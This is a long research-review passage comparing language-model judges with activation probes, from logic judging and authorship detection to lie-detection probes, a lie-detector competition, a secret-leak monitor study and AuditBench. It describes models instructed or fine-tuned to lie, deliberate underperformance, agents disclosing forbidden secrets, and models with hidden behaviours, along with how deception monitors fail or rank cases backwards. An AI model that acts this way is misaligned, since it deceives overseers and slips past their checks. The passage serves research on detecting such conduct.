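In the sabotage tests, the text monitors never saw the agent's secret side task. But a judge can also go wrong after reading everything it needs. When the judge is a language model, researchers can train a probe on its activations and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the judge's answers. All the evidence is in the prompt, so if the probe is more accurate, the judge's answers make poor use of that evidence, which is the situation V-information describes.

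### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation and sometimes a swap of two things mentioned in the sentence.

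The model answered YES 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. Reversing the order of the options changed nothing. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's residual vectors after layer 18. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

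Some of the probe's score didn't depend on the premises, because a negated conclusion often sounds odd by itself. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.817. The evidence is more convincing when the invalid conclusion uses the same words in different roles. In these cases, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the activations must reflect a comparison between the conclusion and the premises. On the full set, word overlap between the premises and the conclusion scored 0.759, and a classifier on text embeddings scored 0.642.

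### A threshold in the wrong place

When a model has to choose between YES and NO, it picks the word with the higher logit. The logit margin is the difference between the two:

$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h.$$

Here $h$ is the final residual vector after rescaling, and $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the rows of the vocabulary matrix for the two words. The judge answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero. The margin therefore works like the score of a linear probe whose weights come from the model's ordinary training. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can compute the margin, as with the self-report logit in the lie detection tests.

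Ranking the 1,200 conclusions by this margin, which requires no probe or labels, gives an AUROC of 0.887. The improvement over chance is about five sixths of the probe's. The model still answered YES every time because all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6.2, 5.2 and 4.4, and three invalid ones have margins of 4.8, 4.0 and 3.0. The mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is about 1, which gives the same offset as in the experiment. In eight of the nine pairings of a valid conclusion with an invalid one, the valid one has the higher margin, so the AUROC is 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES six times and gets three right. Even a margin of 3.0 corresponds to 95% YES and 5% NO. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.2 makes five of the six answers correct.

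Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins. They fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

The right threshold depends on how the question is phrased. When the researchers reused a threshold with a different phrasing, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63–75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. They also varied the phrasing, answer words and option order for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while each model's AUROC changed much less.

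Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting the threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly corrected the threshold and did little to help the model tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. A new threshold alone can't raise accuracy that far, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

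A judge scored only by its written yes or no may therefore rank the cases well and still look useless.

### Larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappears in larger versions of Qwen3. (The leads in the last row differ slightly from the rounded scores above them.)

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
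| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's margins were fine, but its written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. A study that compared the probe only with the written answers would have found a larger gap at 8B than at 4B, and might have concluded that the bigger model's answers leave out more of the information in its activations.

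Even in the larger models, the margin seems to lack a little information. The interval for the 0.008 lead runs from just above zero to 0.019. The probe was right in 63% of the 82 cases that the 4B model got wrong. But it also made mistakes where the model was right, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's 93.2%.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons by comparing the margin with a probe.

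| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | Ranks the cases well | Ranks the cases well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks the cases well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

By this scheme Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, and the probe's extra 0.076 is a small concealed part.

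The researchers built a maze task to check that the method doesn't find hidden answers everywhere. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model is asked whether a stated final position is correct. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

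With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so a linear probe could recover little. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The researchers present this as a smaller version of the logic result, but here more than half of the probe's lead over guessing is missing from the margin, so this case is closer to concealment. Their claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits holds for the logic task but may not hold for tasks that a model can only partly solve.

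Some failures fall outside the three diagnoses. In one test, the answers were arbitrary letters, B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. A new threshold can't fix that, because it doesn't change the ranking.

### When the model writes the conclusion itself

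Restricting the answer to one word prevents its length and style from revealing anything. Villuri and colleagues adopted this design after testing models that write the conclusion themselves, where ten features of the visible answer outperformed a probe. Their first labels, which counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, had hidden this problem because the features (0.870) and the probe (0.856) scored nearly the same on them.

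Keyword labels favour long, complete answers, so a probe that detects length will appear to detect correctness. It will also work on new logical structures, because length predicts the label there too. When two language models labelled the answers more carefully, the share labelled correct dropped from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the visible features then predicted correctness much better than the probe did.

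Probes that read the activations before the model wrote anything did no better. Four measures of how hard the problem was, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed all of these probes. The activations may still contain extra information, but these tests don't show it.

### Ranking answers to a factual question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about hidden knowledge. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score $S$ ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$,

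$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. This is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. An offset shared by all the answers cancels out, so a misplaced threshold can't produce a gap.

A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities and internal if it also uses the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score. The researchers tried three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Their internal score was a linear probe.

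One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
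| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly. But it scores all six candidates below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would reject both correct answers.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe's average $K$ exceeded the best external score's by 14% for Llama-3-8B, 57% for Gemma, and 40% on average across those two models and Mistral-7B. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 would count as 14%.

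The probability of "True" was the best external score in every comparison, so these models are better at checking an answer than at producing it. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong candidates even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The definition requires comparing against every possible external score, but the study tried only three, so a better one could shrink the gap. The probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while none of the three scores learned from labelled answers. The probability of "True" also puts confident judgments very close together near 1, as with the tie at 0.980, and a logit margin between "True" and "False" might have separated some of them.

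The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the logic task puts everything the model needs into the prompt, while these questions require it to recall obscure facts. Measuring both with the same margin and the same amount of training would be useful.

### Telling human writing from AI writing

A judge could in principle also infer who wrote a text from reading it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The texts were chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters.

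Laubrock divides the judgment into two stages, adapting the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of human judgment. During encoding, the language model turns cues in the text into an internal representation. During readout, it turns that representation into an answer. A probe tests the encoding, so if the probe does well and the answers do badly, the problem is in the readout.

The score for the answers was again a logit margin, the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". The AUROCs in the table are converted from the study's own measure of sensitivity, and those for the probes and the answers are medians over the models.

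| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-count classifier | 0.89 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| Answers, base models | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Answers, post-trained models | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The probes do far better than the judge's answers, but a classifier that counts words does at least as well as the probes. So the evidence is in the words themselves, and the table mainly compares classifiers trained on labelled texts with a judge that wasn't.

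Laubrock, discussing the account by Villuri and colleagues, points out that a bad threshold can't explain AUROCs below 0.5. On the chat messages, most post-trained models had a stronger preference for "AI" on human texts than on AI texts. They treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI. In this collection, the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

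Those cues are right for some collections. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, the Gemma and Qwen probes also ranked the texts backwards. The models therefore don't seem to represent AI authorship as a single property across all kinds of text. They represent many stylistic features, and a probe learns from the labels which of them matter in a given collection.

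Labels also help the judge. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, 8 of the 11 models tested on chat messages gave clearly better answers, as did 4 of the 6 tested on textbook summaries. But the post-trained models remained less accurate than their base models in all five direct comparisons.

### What post-training changes

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version with the same prompt. Laubrock measures sensitivity as $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so 0 is chance and negative values mean a reversed ranking. The average change was −0.34, with an interval from −0.56 to −0.11. With two more versions of the prompt included, the average was −0.29. Individual comparisons were much less stable than the average, and only 8 of the 18 showed a decline with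 all three prompts.

Laubrock used activation patching between two versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model, to find out where the change happens. Apertus judged the textbook summaries with an AUROC of 0.62 before supervised fine-tuning (the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers) and 0.49 after it. Copying the base model's activations at the words of the summary into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 didn't help (0.47), but copying its activations at the question and answer cue after the summary restored the score to 0.61.

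So by the middle of the network, the difference lies mainly in how the model draws on the information when it reaches the question. Below layer 14, Apertus's activations at the summary also carried part of the difference, but those of OLMo 2, another open model, did not.

Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. The Apertus base model's answers ranked the statements backwards (AUROC 0.27), and fine-tuning raised this to 1.00. A probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated ones backwards in the base model, so it had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together. The answers may have followed the same association, but the study didn't check this statement by statement.

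The fine-tuning data may explain the opposite effects. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but a keyword search found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The AUROC of its answers was 0.94 on the newspaper segments and 0.84 on the textbook summaries, compared with about 0.5 on both after training with random labels. On the chat messages, it was 0.34, worse than the 0.44 with random labels. A little training can determine which features the model's answers depend on, but the model may then use those features on texts where they indicate the wrong answer.

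But a readout can be bad even before post-training. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations on the logic task.

### Recognising a model's own writing

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages in Laubrock's collection. With each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, so much of its failure came from using too high a threshold for calling a message AI-written.

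Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tried to recognise a model's writing from its activations. Open models wrote summaries of BBC news articles, one or two sentences long, and a linear classifier had to tell these from the BBC's own summaries. It read the activations of the model that had written the AI summaries, averaged over all tokens. The researchers compared it with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

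$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. We would expect a model to give higher probabilities to the tokens in its own summaries. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
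| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

With the prompt, which included the article, the output probabilities were almost enough. Without the prompt, perplexity did no better than chance on the Llama models and ranked the summaries backwards on Ministral. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral had seen some of the BBC texts in training.

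The classifier's success without the prompt shows that the summaries themselves contain enough information to tell who wrote them, since the text-only ceiling applies when one model re-reads all the texts. A text-only baseline might do nearly as well, especially if BBC summaries follow a house style, but the comparison with perplexity can't show this because perplexity involves no training. People wrote all the other summaries, so a classifier could separate them from the model's without recognising anything specific to that model.

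In a second experiment, which required finer distinctions, the researchers used different random vectors to steer copies of the same model while the copies wrote texts, then gave the finished texts to the unsteered model. A small neural network reading the unsteered model's activations identified which of two vectors had shaped a text 99.1% of the time, and 89.3% of the time after another program had paraphrased the text. The steering must therefore leave traces in the choice of words, although the researchers found no obvious ones by reading. Detection fell to chance when a model from a different family had written the text.

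*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector, used the activations of a model that didn't write the texts. It gave pairs of human and AI texts to this observer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found at each layer the direction along which the activations differed most within the pairs. A new text's score is its average position along these directions. The AI texts came from four models, including ChatGPT and Claude-instant.

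The detector's reported AUROC averaged 94.9%, compared with about 54% for asking a language model who had written the text and about 84% for a text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data. The detector led the classifier by 35 points with 16 training pairs (90% against 56%), but by only 3 points with 1,024 pairs (95% against 92%). The choice of observer mattered even more, with averages ranging from 50% for GPT-Neo-2.7B to 95% for Llama-3.1-8B.

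Binoculars, one of the competing detectors, compares the predictions of two fixed models, and training data only set its threshold. A real AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, yet the AUROC reported for Binoculars on the same test texts rises from 82% to 90% as the number of training pairs grows. Chen and colleagues therefore probably computed their AUROCs from yes-or-no classifications. If so, the 54% for direct questions may be another case like Qwen's, and a logit margin could have scored higher.

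### Insecure code and judgments of quality

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* makes a similar comparison with five open models that review code for security flaws. Each test case pairs a vulnerable function with its corrected version. A probe on each model's activations was trained on other pairs, then tested on real flaws of types it hadn't seen. It gave the vulnerable function the higher score in 61–67% of pairs, depending on the model, while guessing would get 50%.

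The reviewers usually gave both functions the same written verdict, even after a chain of thought, so their verdicts couldn't be used to tell which function was safer. The probe also ranked the functions more accurately than the reviewers' YES and NO logits did, under every prompt tried. This second comparison is more informative because a general tendency to call code safe or unsafe affects both functions alike and can't change their order. The reviewers may have a threshold problem, but their activations also seem to contain a signal about safety that isn't reflected in their verdicts or logits. The signal is weak, since the probe still gets at least a third of the pairs wrong.

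*JudgeBreak* extends the comparison to matters of taste, with 95 tests covering creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. Each test involved picking the better of two texts. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best alternative, which could be a reward model (trained on human preferences to score text) or GPT-5.4 as a judge without examples. The probes used activations from a different model than the judge, so the gap doesn't show that the judge's own activations held information missing from its verdict.

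The probes came first in 43 of the 95 tests, so their higher average depends partly on a few large wins. The largest was on creative writing rated by experts, where probes agreed with the experts 96% of the time and reward models 11–15% of the time. Anyone with a few expert ratings could see that the reward models were consistently wrong and reverse their choices. That would raise their agreement to 85–89% and reduce the gap from more than 80 points to about 10.

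Optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed its gap with the probes on some tasks. The judge still changed some choices when the two texts swapped places, and it remained behind the probes on the hardest creative and specialised writing. Where the human raters disagreed with each other, for example about creativity, no method got above 57%.

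## How far the advantage carries over to new data and stronger judges

A probe's lead over a judge on one dataset matters little in practice if it disappears on kinds of lies the probe never trained on. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, reported an encouraging early result. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in scenarios such as insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance. Parrack and colleagues later added scores from Apollo's probes to a text monitor, and Cooney and colleagues tried an Apollo probe on models trained to lie.

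The main probe was trained on very simple data. The researchers placed each true scientific statement after two different instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. The probe learned to use the activations at the statement's tokens to distinguish the two cases. Because every statement was true, the training labels recorded only which instruction the model had received.

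GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. It did about as well as the probe, even though the researchers had put more work into the probe. The probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The researchers took this as a sign that it partly detects text about deception, whether or not the text is deceptive.

Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

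### Probes on other kinds of deception

Sachin Kumar tested transfer more systematically in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using four sizes of Gemma 3 and three datasets. In the first dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions falsely. In the second, the model plays a character who deceives someone. In the third, the model's answer contradicts what it seems to believe. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

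| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe scored perfectly on its own kind of data, but four of the six transfers to another kind scored below 0.5. Transfer was sometimes better in smaller models. In one with 4 billion parameters, the role-play probe scored 0.87 on instructed lies and 0.85 on contradicted beliefs.

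Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new dataset didn't help, so Kumar argues that different kinds of deception lie along different directions in the activations. But the averages reported for this check don't match the table. The baseline mean transfer AUROC for the largest model is given as 0.60, while the six values above average 0.42.

The first probe was detecting the instruction to lie, or some effect of that instruction, whether or not the answer was true. The model gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of the cases where the prompt told it to lie. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe separated these failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for successful lies.

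The probes also failed when the writing style changed. When the prompt asked the largest model to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, among other styles, the average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data, and the new probe scored 0.983 on the other four. He concludes that narrow training data caused the failure. But the second experiment also used a different layer, and at that layer a probe trained without any of the styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the choice of layer, and the rest from the more varied training data.

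An independent test fed Apollo's released transcripts to five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of three datasets averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, depending on the model, but averaged 0.468 on the other two. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. The role-play data are free dialogue and the underperformance data are multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the failure. The small models were only reading text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the test doesn't show what happens inside a small model when it lies.

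### How a score turns upside down

An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe still separates the two classes well in the new data but ranks them in the wrong order. This can happen if the label is correlated with an unrelated feature in the training data.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one. The second is 2 if the reply breaks an instruction and −2 if it follows one. In the training data, every false statement also breaks an instruction, so the lies sit at $(1, 2)$ and the honest replies at $(-1, -2)$. The difference of means points along $w = (1, 2)$, and the probe scores lies 5 and honest replies −5.

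Now suppose that in the new data the false replies follow the instruction and the true ones break it.

| Reply | Activations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False, follows the instruction | $(1, -2)$ | $1 - 4 = -3$ |
| True, breaks the instruction | $(-1, 2)$ | $-1 + 4 = 3$ |

Every lie scores below every honest reply, so the AUROC is 0. The first number still separates the lies from the honest replies perfectly, but the second outweighs it. Reversing the sign of the scores would fix the results on this dataset but ruin them on the original one, and nobody can tell which sign a new dataset needs without some labelled examples from it.

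The remedy is to train on data in which all four combinations of true or false and following or breaking are equally common. The lies then average $(1, 0)$ and the honest replies $(-1, 0)$. The second number in the difference of means is therefore zero, and the probe works on both kinds of data.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked a model for simple sums and told it to put its answers in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. Nearly all earlier probes rated the correct answers as more likely to be lies than the wrong ones.

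They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' answers with those of the ordinary assistant. In the first version, only the false answers come with a character prompt, so the label can be inferred from the system prompt alone. In the second, both answers appear after the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

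| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Square brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

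The last probe is their own, and its training data mainly adds questions where the system prompt orders the wrong answer, so obeying means answering falsely. After such training, a perfect score on the square brackets is unsurprising. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence that the probe carries over to new data, because the training data contained no characters.

The repair may not cover other accidental features. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the square brackets and two similar tests but scored 0.171 on role-played characters with the same prompt, so something else must have caused its errors. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claim as a lie whenever the ordinary assistant would disagree with it, although a model that has fully taken on the role may not represent the claim as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results with FIBS also suggest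 that broader training data improve transfer.

### A competition between detectors

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for open models. According to Cadenza Labs' competition page, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the organisers would rank entries by average AUROC on hidden test sets, and nine independent teams would create the data. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, has published a detailed account of its entry.

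The competition had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model further questions and consult a trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different ways, such as one that claimed Somalia is a type of pasta.

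The organisers labelled lies much as Anthropic does, by comparing a statement with what the model had consistently said when it wasn't under pressure to lie. They didn't require an intention to mislead, so they also counted as a lie a reply in which the model announced a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise" and then said Ankara was in Luxembourg.

EleutherAI's text method used the judge four times for each reply:

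1. With the suspect's reply hidden, the judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge.
2. The judge sees the reply and rewrites it as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging.
3. The judge checks the reply against what it knows and chooses between "honest" and "deceptive". A single confident false claim is enough for "deceptive".
4. The judge chooses again with the two options in the opposite order.

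For the white-box track, the team kept this method and added a score from the suspect itself. They showed the suspect its conversation as if someone else were auditing it, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". This score had the same weight as the judge's. The team used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge had found no claim it could check.

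The table gives AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| Organisers' probe, averaged over tokens | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
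| Organisers' "Did you lie?" probe | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI, with internal access | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Internal access raised EleutherAI's score by only 0.019. The activations may account for little of that gain, because the probe applies to few cases, while the self-evaluation applies to every case and uses output probabilities rather than activations. Neither the self-evaluation nor the self-report logit in the hidden-goal tests needs a trained classifier.

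Using the judge better made a much larger difference. On Notus, the organisers' judge was close to guessing, while EleutherAI's four-step method reached 0.885. Much of any detection gap measured against the organisers' judge there would therefore have come from its prompt. A stronger judge also helped. In the first week, another team's text method reached 90% balanced accuracy, ahead of every white-box entry at the time, but the organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

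On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI with about 0.95 on text and 0.97 with internal access. It fine-tuned a model with LoRA and needed a single pass for each case. All these scores come from the validation sets, and teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. EleutherAI tried about 290 detectors. The organisers had not announced the results on the hidden test data when EleutherAI published its account.

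The organisers' probes did badly partly because their performance varied so much between models. The probe that averaged over tokens scored 0.950 on Iris with Qwen and 0.475 with Nemotron. This may be partly because 19 of the 23 development datasets that EleutherAI lists came from Qwen models and only one came from Nemotron.

After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. The full collection has 28 kinds of data and 6,168 cases. Each probe did very well on some kinds of data but ranked lies significantly below honest answers on at least one.

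### Why the judge did so well

A judge can often guess what the suspect believes, even though it can't observe this directly, because language models train on much of the same text and tend to learn the same facts. For example, if the suspect calls Somalia a pasta, a judge that has learned that Somalia is a country can assume the suspect has learned this too.

EleutherAI tested how far this advantage extends by using a reply that doesn't itself reveal whether the model is lying. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie for the questions the model always got right and honest for the others.

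A judge who saw only the reply would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Three judges from different model families, who also saw the question, scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among only the questions a judge could answer, or only those it couldn't, its ability to spot lies was indistinguishable from chance. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's.

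The team also suspects that some lies can be detected from their style, because a model sometimes hedges for longer before lying. The team describes its evidence for this as anecdotal.

Shared knowledge helps only if the lie concerns something the judge also knows. EleutherAI expects the method to weaken as models become more capable, especially when the judge is weaker than the suspect. If an AI agent weighs the evidence from a new experiment dishonestly, the judge can't look up the right conclusion. An agent can also mislead without making a false claim, by leaving out a failed test or stressing the wrong result. Fine-tuning can also mislead the judge by removing knowledge from one model that the other still has.

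The team doesn't think text alone can solve lie detection robustly. But its results show that datasets of false factual claims are poorly suited to measuring what activations add, since a judge can do well on them by checking facts.

### An untuned monitor and a trained word count

The competition improved the judge by giving it a better procedure. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, instead compared an untuned monitor with a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. In the paper's setup, an AI agent holds a secret that its operator has forbidden it to share, such as a password-like token for deploying software. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in.

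The detectors have to pick out the step in which the agent will reveal the secret, before the agent writes anything. A linear probe reads the activations at the last token of the agent's input. The main text monitor, a commercial model called Jev, reads the same conversation with the secret masked and estimates the probability that the next reply will reveal it. The third detector is a TF-IDF classifier. Raghav compared each step only with steps from the same scenario and round, so a detector couldn't score higher by treating early rounds as risky.

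On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, the word-based classifier 0.96 and Jev 0.75. The classifier's score shows that the text contained nearly all the evidence and that Jev lacked the training to use it. The probe's lead of 0.02 over the classifier is within the noise. On the development data, where every test scenario was new to the detectors, the probe's lead was 0.035, which is small but reliable.

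The probe's advantage may be larger at low false-alarm rates. It caught 31 of 38 leaks while flagging 5.5% of steps in episodes where the agent never gave in. Jev caught 10 at a similar false-alarm rate, and the word-based classifier also caught fewer than the probe. A stronger text classifier might match the probe.

Judges can rank cases backwards too. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent, Jev scored 0.40 on the development data. GPT-5-nano, the monitor in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, scored 0.36 even though it could read the agent's reasoning. The probe reached 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86.

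The probe flags permitted disclosures too, so it doesn't specifically detect broken rules. In further episodes, some of which allowed the agent to share the secret, it flagged at least 97% of both permitted and forbidden disclosures made just after the agent had read the secret. Among other disclosures, it flagged 61% of the forbidden ones and 33% of the permitted ones. The probe also gives little advance warning. A retrained probe scored 0.75 at predicting whether the next step would leak the secret and 0.53 at predicting whether the episode ever would.

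### An auditor with internal tools

Each detector described so far looks for something chosen in advance, but an auditor often has to find out what is wrong with a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to them. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses about its behaviour.

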